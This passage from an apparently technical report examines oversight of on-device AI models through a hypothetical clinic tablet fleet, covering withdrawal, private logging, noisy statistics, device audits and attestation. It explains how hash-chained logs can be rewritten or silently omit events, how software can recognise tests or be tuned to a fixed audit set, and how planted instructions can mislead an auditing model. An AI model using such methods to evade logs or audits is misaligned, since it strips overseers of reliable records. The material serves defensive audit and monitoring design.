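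The maker of a journaling app replied with a similar complaint, and said the app still worked on devices with iOS 26. The two complaints suggest that an update can improve a model in general and still make it useless for a particular task. But they are anecdotes about unfinished software, and Apple may have corrected the problem before it released iOS 27 in September, so they don't show that the finished model refuses health prompts more often.

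App makers can use these test versions to find such problems before most users do. They should also plan for a model that suddenly stops producing useful output. The health app could show a plain chart of the user's readings when it gets no summary. Developers who use Chrome's built-in model need a similar plan because Google warns that the browser may delete Gemini Nano at any time, even during a session, if the computer is short of storage.

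### Withdrawing a build

To withdraw a product model, the operator removes it from the signed list of approved builds and tells each tablet to stop using it. The tablet should also delete any backup copy, or it may return to the withdrawn build if a later update fails. According to Uptane, a device with very old software may need an intermediate version before it can install the newest, so it can't update if the operator has removed that version.

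If a tablet hasn't connected, the operator can phone the clinic and ask staff to stop using the affected function. It can also mail them the new build on a memory stick. Installing from the stick is safe as long as the tablet makes its usual checks, because a signature doesn't depend on how the file arrived.

Platform makers have the most direct control over withdrawal. Google can replace Chrome's model automatically and deletes it from computers that no longer qualify. A computer's owner may find it harder to remove the model. 9to5Google (2026) reports that Chrome downloads it again after a user deletes the file, unless the user also turns off on-device AI in the settings.

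Nobody can withdraw a model that users have installed themselves. After the GPT-4o rollback, a commentator quoted by the Marketing AI Institute pointed out that OpenAI couldn't have done the same with an open model. A maker can take down the download page, publish a warning and offer a corrected version, but the old files stay on people's computers, and other sites may still have copies. The app that runs the model could check a list of withdrawn files whenever it is online and warn the owner. The list would miss many copies, because quantizing or fine-tuning a model creates a file with a different hash. Owners can also ignore the warning, and most owners of the exposed Ollama servers that Xu and colleagues tracked didn't even install security fixes.

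## Keeping records and gathering statistics without collecting conversations

To find faults that need fixing, an operator can keep a log on each device, which stays there until someone needs it, and gather statistics that reveal little about any one user. Collecting every conversation would also help, but people would lose most of the privacy they gain from a local model.

### What to record

After a complaint, an investigator usually needs to know which build was running, what the safeguards decided, what the device did and whether anything failed. A log can record all of this without storing the text of the conversation. The table shows one entry from a hypothetical clinic tablet whose guard has just blocked a question about a burn.

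| Field | Invented entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 11,482 | Gives the order of events even if the clock is wrong |
| Time | 14 October 2026, 09:42 | Lets staff match the entry to a complaint |
| Build | Build 9: clinic model 3.1, runtime 8.2, template 14 | Lets an investigator run the same build again |
| Safeguard decision | Guard 2.0 scored the prompt 0.86, limit 0.80, blocked | Explains why the nurse got no answer |
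| Tool action | Opened guideline page "Burns", September 2026 | Records what the nurse saw instead |
| Errors | None | Separates a fault from a decision |
| Content | Not stored | Protects the nurse and the patient |
| Hash of the previous entry | 7c1e…04 | Reveals later changes |

A tablet that runs several checks should separately log each decision, such as each of the four that SAFESHIELD makes. Otherwise, nobody will know which check blocked an answer.

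Log entries for tool actions need exact details, such as who received a message. If a tablet sends a patient's summary to the wrong clinic, an entry that reads only "message sent" won't show the mistake. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that a draft internet standard for AI agents leaves such details out of its minimum log fields. Zhao also warns against relying too much on a logged confirmation, which shows that somebody tapped "yes" under a nurse's account but not that the nurse understood the consequences.

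Logging of this kind takes very little time or storage. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a log for AI agents that also records who approved each action and which documents the model had retrieved. They left out the model's written reasoning, partly for privacy. In tests on an ordinary computer, mostly with simulated events, each entry took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. With one entry of that size per prompt, a clinic tablet handling 40 prompts a day would produce about 7.5 MB a year.

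Conversation text is worth storing when an investigator couldn't explain a failure without it, as with the two toys whose safeguards weakened over time. A clinic tablet, for example, could keep encrypted text for 14 days so that a nurse who notices a wrong dose can still attach the conversation to a report.

### Encryption, retention and access

Encryption protects the log if someone steals the tablet. With public-key encryption, the tablet can encrypt the text of each entry but can't decrypt it, because only the clinic or the operator has the secret key. This also prevents nurses from reading those entries on the tablet, so the app needs a second copy that opens with the nurse's passcode.

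Investigators should see only the entries they need, so Bindschaedler and colleagues give each entry its own key and hand over only the keys for those entries. However, they derive these keys from a shared key for the whole batch, so a court that obtained that shared key could read every entry in the batch.

Deleting old entries would break the hash chain, which links each entry to the one before. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that avoids this by erasing only the encrypted text at the end of the retention period. The system keeps the rest of the entry, including a hash of the text, and adds a new entry to record the erasure. The hash can still reveal a short text. If a nurse typed only a drug's name, someone could hash every drug name and look for a match. The software can prevent this by adding a random number to the text before hashing it, then erasing the number along with the text.

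The operator should keep text for a short period and the other fields for longer, within legal limits. Because most flags are wrong, nurses should be able to see what the tablet has stored about them and add a comment.

### How a hash chain reveals changes

In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the previous hash:

*h*ₙ = hash(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*)

Suppose someone changes "blocked" to "allowed" in entry 11,482. The hash of that entry will no longer match the copy stored in entry 11,483, so anyone who checks the chain will find the mismatch. To hide the change, the person would have to recalculate every later hash. That is easy for someone who controls the tablet's software, so the chain offers little protection unless somebody else holds a recent hash.

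The clinic tablets can send the operator their latest hash each time they connect, even if they send nothing else. They should also send the number of log entries. *BioFirewall* (2026) recommends keeping both outside the log, because a log that has lost its last 50 entries is still a valid hash chain.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested whether they could detect tampering at ten places in a log of 10,000 entries. Using the chain alone, they detected nine of the ten edits but missed the one to the final entry, because there was no later entry to check it against. They also detected none of the cases in which someone had written a second, consistent version of the log. Comparing the log with hashes published elsewhere revealed every change.

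The operator's copy protects only the log entries made before the last connection. In a normal week, someone could still rewrite up to about 280 newer entries without leaving a trace.

### Events that the device never recorded

A valid hash chain doesn't show that the device recorded everything, or that the entries were true when written. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with aider, an AI coding assistant. They added a hash chain to aider's log, then made the software omit the model's reply in 14 runs and insert an invented sentence in another 14. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

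Gaps also occur by accident. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, another coding assistant, and found tool calls missing from 19 of 28 records. When the model tried to call several tools at once, the software rejected the calls and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection.

People often miss such problems when they read the log. When Dai and colleagues showed records to human reviewers, a majority of them spotted the alteration in 37% of altered records and wrongly suspected 10% of genuine ones.

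Zhao gives a short proof that no better check of the log would solve this. Suppose two weeks are identical except that in the second a tablet also sends a forbidden message and leaves it out of the log. The two logs are the same, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same result for both weeks. That result will be wrong for one of them unless it is "undetermined".

Comparing a program's record with a second one that the program doesn't control can reveal alterations. Dai and colleagues kept a second record of everything that passed between the assistant and the model. In one set of runs, the comparison revealed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 genuine records.

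If a clinic tablet sends messages, the clinic's mail server can supply a second record to check against the tablet's log. An answer that only appears on an offline screen leaves no record outside the tablet. The operating system could count how often the model runs, and a count of 281 beside a log of 280 entries would show that one run was not logged. But the counter is on the same tablet, so it is more useful against a faulty app than against someone who has taken over the whole device.

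### Holding the log until a connection

When an operator has a reason to collect log entries, the tablet can queue them until it connects. It should remove an entry from the queue only after the server confirms receipt. If the connection drops during the transfer, the tablet resends the entries and the server uses their numbers to discard duplicates. The server should also record when it received each entry, in case the tablet's clock is wrong.

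Storage is rarely a problem. Each entry is 512 bytes, so the entries from 90 days without a connection would take up only 1.8 MB, and a week's 280 entries upload in less than a second at 2 megabits a second. If the tablet does run short of space, it should delete stored conversations first and log that it did so.

The delay can also distort statistics. If the clinic tablets connect irregularly, about 1,900 of them will still be missing from a week's figures seven days later, mostly those in clinics with poor connections. The operator should therefore wait before comparing one week with another.

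### Reports, counters and secure totals

An operator can learn from many devices in several ways.

| Method | What leaves the device | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary report | A conversation the user chose to send | Explaining a failure | Users report only what they notice |
| Counters | Exact numbers from each device | Spotting a bad update | Can expose one clinic or person |
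| Secure aggregation | Numbers that only make sense when added up | Exact totals for the fleet | Comparing two totals can expose someone |
| Differential privacy | Noisy answers, or data for a noisy total | Measuring common events | Hides rare events |
| Protected hardware | Encrypted data, which can include text | Questions that depend on the text | The hardware may have security flaws |

Voluntary reports give the most detail. If the hypothetical dosage fault causes 20 wrong answers a day and nurses notice and report one in 20, the operator gets about one report a day, with the text it needs to find the cause. The tablet should show the nurse exactly what it will send and offer to remove the patient's details.

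Counters need no effort from users. If the average number of blocked prompts per tablet rises from 6 to 15 a week after an update, the operator can start by checking the update. But in a clinic with two nurses, a count of self-harm alerts may be traceable to one person.

Secure aggregation lets the operator learn the fleet's total count without learning any single tablet's count. In a simple version, two tablets agree on a secret random number, such as 412. One tablet has three alerts, so it adds 412 and sends 415. The other has none, so it subtracts 412 and sends −412. The operator adds the two messages and gets 3, but can't work out either tablet's count.

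If the second tablet goes offline before sending its number, the sum is useless. Older methods deal with this through several rounds of messages, so the devices have to stay online. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a Google method that needs only one message from each device. Small, changing groups of devices help to decrypt the total. This would suit tablets that connect once a week, as long as enough of them are available to serve in those groups.

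An exact total can still reveal something about one person. If the operator gets a total for 5,000 tablets and another for all but one of them, the difference is the excluded tablet's count.

### Adding noise to the answers

Differential privacy prevents this kind of subtraction by adding random noise. Its strength depends on a parameter, ε (epsilon). Changing one device's data can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. When ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7.

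In local differential privacy, each device adds noise before it sends anything. Suppose each of the 5,000 clinic tablets reports whether its guard raised an alert of the most serious kind that week. (The hypothetical guard flags about six prompts per tablet each week, so almost every tablet would report yes if the question covered all flags.) Each tablet sends the true answer with probability 0.731 and the opposite answer otherwise. A tablet with an alert is 0.731 ÷ 0.269 = 2.7 times as likely to report yes as a tablet without one, which corresponds to ε = 1.

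If 2% of the tablets, or 100, really had an alert, the expected share of yes answers is:

0.731 × 0.02 + 0.269 × 0.98 = 27.8%

That is about 1,391 tablets. If no tablet had an alert, the expected number would be 1,345, so 100 real alerts add only 46 yes answers. The operator can correct for the noise:

estimated share = (observed share − 0.269) ÷ (0.731 − 0.269)

The standard error of this estimate is:

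√(0.278 × 0.722 ÷ 5,000) ÷ 0.462 = 1.4 percentage points

A 95% interval around 2% would run from about −0.7% to 4.7%, so the operator couldn't be confident that any alerts had occurred. With 5 million devices, the standard error would be only 0.04 percentage points. The tablets' users do get strong privacy, since a tablet that reports yes has only about a 5% chance of having had an alert.

Central differential privacy adds noise once, after combining the true answers. With ε = 1, a common method would typically change the total of 100 by about 1.4 tablets, or 0.03 percentage points. Data from 5,000 tablets with central noise is therefore more informative than data from 5 million with local noise. But nurses have to trust whatever handles the true answers before the noise is added. Secure aggregation and protected hardware can reduce how much they have to trust the operator.

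Reporting every week makes the operator's estimate much more accurate but weakens the privacy protection. The average of a year's 52 weekly surveys with local noise would have a standard error of about 0.2 points. But an operator who could link each tablet's reports could distinguish a tablet that had an alert every week, with about 38 yes answers out of 52, from one that had none, with about 14. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* explains that the company limits how many reports each user contributes for this reason, and doesn't attach identifiers to them.

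### Why rare severe events disappear

Suppose three clinic tablets give advice that contributes to a death. With local noise, the estimated count for the fleet has a standard error of about 69 tablets, so those three have no visible effect on it. A fixed number of cases is harder to find in a larger fleet. With 5 million devices, the standard error is a much smaller share of the fleet but rises to about 2,200 devices, so a fault that harmed 2,000 people might go unnoticed.

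Adding noise centrally works much better for this, and three cases might stand out, though a single case wouldn't. The privacy guarantee requires the published figure to look much the same whether or not any one tablet is included, so a method that reliably revealed a single death would break it.

Operators can't determine what went wrong from even a clear rise in alerts. They can use statistics for common problems, such as a build that refuses too often, but for rare, severe events they have to rely on voluntary reports, complaints and investigation of individual devices.

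### What Apple and Google can learn

Apple has for years added noise to data on users' devices. According to Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale*, its system reached hundreds of millions of users. The noise matters much less at that scale than in a fleet of 5,000 devices.

Apple uses differential privacy to learn which prompts are popular in Genmoji, a feature that draws custom emoji. Apple polls randomly selected devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics, asking whether each has seen a particular fragment of a prompt. Some devices send a random answer, and Apple sets the amount of this noise so that hundreds of people must use a term before it can show up. Apple can therefore learn that people often ask for dinosaurs in cowboy hats, but it can't find a request that only one person made.

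Emails are too long for this method, so Apple has a language model write artificial emails and sends numerical representations of them to some devices. Each device compares these with a few of its owner's recent emails and sends back a noisy report of which one is closest. Apple learns which topics are common without receiving any real email. It can test its email summaries on the artificial emails that are most often closest, but it can't learn from those tests whether a summary of a real email left out something important.

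Google's system can produce statistics that depend on the text itself, because the text leaves the device. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes its use in Recorder, an app on Pixel phones. If users agree, their phones encrypt some transcripts and upload them to protected hardware designed to keep even Google from reading them. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model sorts the transcripts by topic. The system counts the topics, adds noise centrally for differential privacy (ε = 1), and gives Google only the noisy totals.

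Google can use this to learn how many people record business meetings or notes to themselves. A model inside the hardware can also grade the app's summaries, which comes closer to measuring safety. But Google can't read a summary that gets a low grade to see what went wrong. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) describes a related method that groups chatbot conversations and produces a noisy list of keywords for each group, so developers don't have to choose every topic in advance.

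*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a phone can control what happens to its data by attaching a list of the programs allowed to process the upload. A key service, which also runs in protected hardware, gives the decryption key only to those programs. The phone uploads data only if the key service's software and the list of programs both appear in a public log, so outsiders can inspect the code and notice if Google changes it.

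Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that someone might learn about the data from the length of an upload or from how the hardware uses its memory, and that the system depends on the hardware's maker not conspiring with Google. The protection described in their paper applies to each upload separately, while Google's announcement describes protection for each user. The two are equivalent only if each person's phone uploads once in the period.

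Gascón and Raykova say that researchers regularly discover new weaknesses in protected hardware, which is why Google added secure aggregation as a second layer. Google plans to use the combination for SafetyCore, the part of Android that supports safety features such as filters for unwanted content. It wants to measure these filters' accuracy while keeping users' content on their phones, which is close to what the clinic operator needs.

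A guard's accuracy is hard to measure without seeing the text, because a count of flags doesn't show how many were right. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) had a second AI model judge whether a guard's decisions were correct. On difficult public test sets, the best version was 11 to 26 percentage points more accurate than assuming the guard was always right. That version used GPT-5.4, which no tablet can run and which had to read the text. When the second model received only a noisy numerical fingerprint of each prompt, its accuracy ranged from 0.5 points worse than that assumption to 3.1 points better. An operator who wants to find a guard's mistakes therefore still needs somewhere safe for a capable model to read the prompts.

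### Whether a device should report its user

Guard software on a nurse's tablet already checks what the nurse types. If it also sent the nurse's name to the police when it found something suspicious, it would resemble client-side scanning, which searches content on people's own devices and can report matches to the authorities. The debate over client-side scanning began with encrypted messages, which companies can't scan on their servers.

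In *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), Abelson, Anderson and twelve other security researchers argue that client-side scanning acts against the device's owner, unlike antivirus software, which protects the owner. A government could start by scanning for images of child abuse and later add political material, and users would have trouble finding out. Criminals, hostile states or a violent partner might take over the scanner. People who know how it works could evade it, so honest users would lose privacy while some criminals escaped detection. The researchers found no design that would substantially help the police without putting everyone else at undue risk.

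Supporters argue that scanning devices is the only way to find child abuse material in encrypted messages (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*) and that automatic scans of unencrypted messages have already saved children (Sims, 2026, *The EU just revived a law*). Local models raise the same concern. Anthropic sent more than 15,000 child-safety reports in six months, but nobody sends equivalent reports about conversations that never leave a device.

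Reporting conversations would be harder than reporting known images, because nobody has a list of every way to describe a plan to hurt someone. The device would have to rely on a classifier. Suppose one prompt in a million on the clinic tablets reveals such a plan, or about one every five days. A guard with a false positive rate of 0.1%, far better than the hypothetical guard's 2%, would send about 1,000 false reports in that time. Many would probably concern nurses treating victims of violence.

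Governments haven't settled the question. Apple announced a plan to scan for child abuse images on its devices in 2021 and shelved it in 2022. In November 2026 the British regulator Ofcom said it had no power to regulate devices under the Online Safety Act. It can still order a company to scan private messages with approved software, but Martin found no announcement that any software had been approved. By late November, EU negotiators had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content from a proposed law, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). These rules concern messages and shared files, so they don't determine what a local model's maker should do about prompts.

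One possible compromise is to scan only with the user's consent. Mondaq's *Chat Control* reports that EU governments considered this for encrypted messages but couldn't agree on it. Consent also means less when someone can't easily refuse. A nurse may have to use the clinic's tablet, and the patient whose details are in the prompt may never have been asked.

*Europe Can Protect Children Online Without Surveillance or Age Bans* (Becheva, 2026) proposes software that recognizes when an adult is grooming a child and warns the child without sending anything off the device. This removes the risk of false reports to the police and leaves the child in control. But no other adult learns of the danger unless the child tells someone, which may be too much to ask of a frightened eight-year-old. The software could make telling someone easier by offering to call a helpline or a trusted adult.

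Becheva concedes that whoever updates the software still has a say in what it looks for. An update could also add reporting to a guard that previously worked only on the device. An operator could make such changes easier to notice by borrowing from Google's system and having devices reject any guard missing from a public log. Outsiders could then test each version, though they might not find everything it flags.

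On the clinic tablets, the guard can act locally and send only totals with added noise, while nurses choose which conversations to report. If the operator also needs to know about certain tool actions, such as deleting patient records, it can automatically collect the log entries for those actions without the conversations. It should tell the nurses about this before they start using the tablets.

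## Auditing devices in use

Before release, a tester examines one build under chosen conditions. Months later, a clinic tablet may have an older build, a damaged guard file or an out-of-date guideline page. Staff may have moved it to a district where its emergency numbers are wrong, or started asking it questions nobody expected. Logs and statistics show some of this, but only for tablets that send them. Somebody has to inspect a sample of the devices in use to find the rest.

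Diesel cars show how far results in use can differ from test results. Volkswagen's diesels had passed laboratory emissions tests for years, but in 2014 researchers at West Virginia University reported that two of them had emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. In 2015 the company admitted that its software could recognize a laboratory test and reduce emissions for it, so repeating the test would not have caught the problem.

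### Drawing the sample

The auditor should pick tablets at random from the operator's purchase records. A list of recently connected tablets is easier to use, but it leaves out the tablets most likely to have old software.

Even a random sample contains few of the worst-connected tablets. If the 5,000 hypothetical clinic tablets connect irregularly, as before, about 217 have been offline for more than 30 days, including the 150 that will never connect again. A random sample of 290 would include about 13 of those 217. The auditor can inspect more of this group, then weight the results to match its share of all tablets.

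Suppose the auditor inspects 60 of the 217 and finds 12 faulty, then inspects 230 of the other 4,783 and finds one faulty. Simply adding the two groups gives 13 faults in 290 tablets, or 4.5%, which is too high because the sample contains so many badly connected tablets. The weighted estimate is:

(217 × 12/60 + 4,783 × 1/230) ÷ 5,000 = 1.3%

Some tablets will be impossible to find. The auditor should report them as missing and not replace them with tablets that are easier to reach.

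### Inspecting a tablet

The visit should be unannounced where possible, and the tablet should stay offline at first, or it may update itself and erase the evidence. The auditor then works through these steps:

1. Verify the build by comparing the hashes of the weights, runtime, template, settings and guard with the operator's signed list.
2. Replay a fixed set of prompts, the same at every audit, to find out whether anything has changed.
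3. Replay a fresh set that nobody at the operator has seen.
4. Restart the tablet with the network still off and test the safeguards. The guard should load, an expired permission should lead to the reduced mode, and the help screen should show the right telephone numbers.
5. Compare the log with the operator's copy of its latest hash, and with the clinic's complaints. Ask the nurses about problems they never reported.
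6. Investigate each failure, starting with the same prompt on another tablet that has the same build.
7. Decide whether to repair the tablet, repair the build or withdraw it.

The fixed set loses value if the operator gets hold of it. Developers can tune a build to pass, sometimes without meaning to, by correcting every failure from the last audit. The fresh set helps detect this. Suppose a build refuses 96% of the harmful prompts in the fixed set and 84% of those in the fresh set. The operator may have tuned the build to the fixed set, or the fresh prompts may simply be harder. The auditor can run both sets on an unrelated model to help distinguish these explanations. If the tablet's log stores the prompts, the auditor needs a new fresh set for each audit.

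Volkswagen's software recognized its test, so the auditor should type at least some prompts through the ordinary screen, at the speed of a nurse.

An auditor checking the guard's past decisions may have too many log entries to review, or no permission to read them. Faulkner and colleagues found that a second model can help rank a guard's decisions by how likely they are to be right. With one guard, the top fifth of decisions in the best ranking were right about 37 percentage points more often than the bottom fifth. But the scores used for ranking were unreliable estimates of the guard's overall accuracy. An auditor could use the ranking to choose suspicious decisions for review, but would still need a random sample to estimate the error rate.

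Complaints and medical outcomes can also reveal faults that inspecting a device would miss. In 2007 Australia's joint replacement registry reported that surgeons were replacing one artificial hip, the DePuy ASR, unusually often. The maker recalled it worldwide in 2010.

What to do about a failure depends mostly on how many tablets share its cause:

| Finding | Next check | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
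| One tablet has an altered file | Other tablets at the same clinic | Reinstall the build and find out who changed it |
| Several tablets have an old build | Storage space and the update server | Deliver the new build on a memory stick |
| The guard doesn't load offline | The same test on every tablet model | Use the reduced mode until a fix arrives |
| The approved build gives a wrong dose | The same question on other tablets and the original weights | Turn off dose answers across the fleet, then repair or withdraw the build |

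### How many tablets and how many prompts

Suppose 50 of the 5,000 tablets are faulty and an inspection always recognizes a faulty one. The chance of inspecting *n* tablets and finding no fault is:

(4,950 ÷ 5,000) × (4,949 ÷ 4,999) × …, with one factor for each tablet inspected

This falls below 5% after about 290 inspections. Rarer faults need far more:

| Faulty tablets in the fleet | Inspections for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
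|---|---|
| 500 | 29 |
| 50 | About 290 |
| 5 | About 2,250 |
| 1 | 4,750 |

If an inspection recognizes a faulty tablet only 80% of the time, finding one of the 50 takes about 360 inspections.

If an audit finds no failures in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level. With a failure rate of *p*, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) and equals 5% when *pn* is about 3.

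For example, a build that answers 1,000 dose questions without a mistake could still have an error rate of 0.3%. The hypothetical fleet gets 10,000 dose questions a day, so that rate would mean 30 wrong doses daily.

The auditor can catch a fault with fewer prompts by testing where it is most likely. Catching the invented dosage fault takes about 30,000 ordinary prompts. If the fault affects only dose questions, it appears in one of every 500 dose questions, and about 1,500 of them are enough to catch it.

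The rule also helps when tablets are missing. Suppose the auditor draws 290 at random, can't find nine, and finds no faults in the other 281. Up to 3 ÷ 281, or 1.1%, of the tablets that can be found could still be faulty, which is about 52. All 150 lost tablets could be faulty too, so the fleet could have up to about 200 faulty tablets.

These limits assume independent trials. Asking the same question on 290 identical tablets, with random sampling turned off, is closer to one trial than to 290. An auditor looking for damaged or altered tablets needs to run a short test on many of them. Every tablet shares any fault in the build, so finding one takes thousands of different prompts but only a few tablets.

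### How often to audit

A fault that begins at a random time waits, on average, half the interval until the next audit. If each audit has only a probability *d* of finding it, the average wait is:

interval × (1/*d* − 1/2)

The table shows what this means for a fault that causes 20 wrong doses a day.

| Time between audits | Average wait if every audit finds the fault | Wrong doses | Average wait if half of audits find it | Wrong doses |
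|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 300 | 45 days | 900 |
| 91 days | 46 days | 910 | 137 days | 2,730 |
| 365 days | 183 days | 3,650 | 548 days | 10,950 |

The tablets also take time to receive a correction, so the real totals would be higher.

Spreading the same number of inspections over the year usually finds faults sooner than a single annual audit. If 50 tablets become faulty, one annual audit of 290 tablets finds one of them after about 202 days on average. Inspecting 24 tablets a month finds one after about 127 days, although each monthly audit has only a 21% chance of finding any. A fault shared by every tablet could turn up in the first month. Many faults arrive with an update, so the operator should also audit soon after each new build, once enough tablets have installed it.

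### Checking builds by attestation

Inspecting 2,250 tablets for a good chance of finding just one of five altered ones is hardly practical. Attestation lets an operator check the software on every tablet that connects, without a visit. RFC Editor's *RFC 9334*, which describes a general design for attestation, divides the work among an attester (here the tablet), a verifier that checks its evidence, and a relying party that acts on the result. For the clinic tablets, it could work like this:

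1. As the tablet starts, each piece of software hashes the next before running it. A security chip stores the hashes. *AI Identity* (2026) describes one such chip, the Trusted Platform Module, which records a machine's start-up sequence and configuration.
2. The app, whose own hash is already in the record, adds the hashes of the weights, guard, template and settings.
3. When the tablet connects, the verifier sends it a random number, so that the tablet can't reuse an old reply.
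4. The chip signs the hashes and the number with a secret key that never leaves it.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved builds.
6. The relying party decides what to do. It might renew the tablet's permission to run the model, or refuse to send it patient records.

A model's weights are much larger than most software, so checking them takes longer. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) uses a hash tree. This method splits a file into pieces, hashes each one, then combines the hashes in stages until only one remains. A computer can hash many pieces at the same time.

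Like a signature, attestation identifies software but doesn't show that it is safe. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to a security feature of AMD processors, makes this distinction and adds that a check at launch can't show whether someone has compromised the software since. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the evidence also depends on, among other things, trust in the hardware's maker and whether the verifier's list of approved builds is current. If the operator forgot to remove a withdrawn build from the list, a tablet running that build would still pass.

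### Checking what the device actually ran

Some newer methods check the model while it runs. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes one designed to stop resellers from replacing the language model that a device's maker installed. The method hides a signature in each of the model's layers. While the model generates text, software in a protected part of the processor repeatedly checks the signatures of a few randomly chosen layers. If one is wrong, the device stops the model.

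On an Android 13 test board, this made 4-bit models about 9% slower and increased their energy use by about 7%. Running the whole model inside the protected area made it 473% slower, partly because a phone's protected memory is small.

The chance of catching a change to the model depends on how much of the model was changed and how much text it generates. In one example, four of the model's 36 layers have been altered, and the device checks four layers after every 100 tokens. A single check has a 61% chance of missing the alteration, but the ten checks in a 1,000-token conversation have only a 0.7% chance of all missing it. A 200-token answer gets two checks, which would both miss it 37% of the time. If only one layer were altered, all ten checks would miss it 31% of the time. The device also monitors the model in memory for changes, but the design assumes a trustworthy operating system,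 so it suits a locked clinic tablet better than a laptop whose owner has full control.

A proof of execution also ties a particular result to the program that produced it. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) implements one for microcontrollers, the tiny computers in sensors and appliances. Its signed proof shows that the intended model processed a genuine sensor reading and produced the reported result, without revealing the reading. In a test on image classification, it added only 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to the running time, but a language model is far too big for such a chip.

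*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies a similar idea to guards. Protected hardware signs a statement that a known guard processed a particular prompt and answer. On a tablet with suitable hardware, this would reveal that the guard had silently failed to load, but not that it had run and made the wrong decision. *KNOX* (2026) attests each step of an AI agent's work, including its permissions, so that nobody can later substitute looser ones. An auditor still has to judge whether the original permissions were sensible.

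### Audits inside protected hardware

An auditor may want to keep its test prompts secret from the model's maker, while the maker wants to keep its weights secret from the auditor. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, let both sides send encrypted files to protected hardware, where neither can read the other's. The process has three stages:

1. The maker can have the hardware quantize the model and sign a statement that the small copy came from the original.
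2. The hardware runs the auditor's tests on the model and publishes a signed result, which identifies the exact model and tests by their hashes.
3. When somebody later uses the model on such hardware, they can get a signed statement that their answer came from the model that the auditor tested.

The prototype ran a 4-bit copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 500 prompts from each of three test sets. The 4-bit copy scored 51.4% on a knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for a 16-bit copy on an ordinary graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the lower precision and a shorter context. On a test of toxic requests, 2.4% of the 4-bit copy's answers were toxic, compared with 2.6% for the 16-bit copy, a difference of one answer.

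The protected version generated 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the graphics chip. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the cost on an ordinary processor without protection to the cost on the graphics chip. Adding protection roughly doubled the processor's cost. For an occasional audit, the 15 hours needed to generate 100,000 tokens may matter more than the $5.80.

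Newer hardware has removed much of this delay. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (July 2026) still found a clear delay when a graphics chip ran models in protected mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (August 2026) reported nearly normal speed on a newer chip after changes to the software and settings. Cryptographic proofs can show what a model computed and need no special hardware, but *IMMACULATE* (2026) notes that producing them takes a great deal of computing.

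For the clinic fleet, the auditor could test the compressed model in a data centre and publish its hash, and attestation could then show which tablets have the same file. The test must cover the compressed copy itself because compression can change which requests a model refuses. This also weakens Schnabl and colleagues' suggestion that an audit of the small copy can stand in for one of the original. The data-centre test doesn't cover the tablet's own runtime, so the auditor would still need to test a sample of tablets by hand.

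*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) uses protected hardware to audit private documents and code. A language model inside the hardware reads the files and answers an outsider's questions with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits of information, so 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits, far too little to copy a program.

Rowstron tested this on the public code for 21 research papers, treating the code as private. Each audit took about 20 to 85 minutes. When asked whether the code implemented its paper, the system returned "yes" for 18, "partly" for two and "no" for one. Rowstron then paired each program with the wrong paper, and the system returned "no" every time.

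It was less consistent on questions about the code's quality. Between the two rounds, 18 of the 63 answers changed, although the code was the same. In the first round, it judged one program to be complete and tested, but a coding tool with full access found that the source files were empty shells.

The prototype only imitated protected hardware, and it sent what it read to Google's Gemini model. The files' owner could also plant instructions in them to mislead the auditing model, though a signed record would preserve the evidence. An operator might use a system like this to let outsiders ask about its private complaint files, for example whether it had investigated every report of a wrong dose. But the operator supplies the files, so the system can't detect complaints the operator left out.

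### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Monitoring products after they are sold is called post-market surveillance, and a case involving medical devices shows how it can fail. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone not approved for medical use. It hired a German company, TÜV Rheinland, to audit its quality system. According to the European Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, the auditor made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. It never inspected the business records or ordered tests of the implants. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported ruptures.

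This case doesn't show that payment influenced the auditor, which the manufacturer had also deceived. An experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat provides better evidence. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers made these changes to auditing together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

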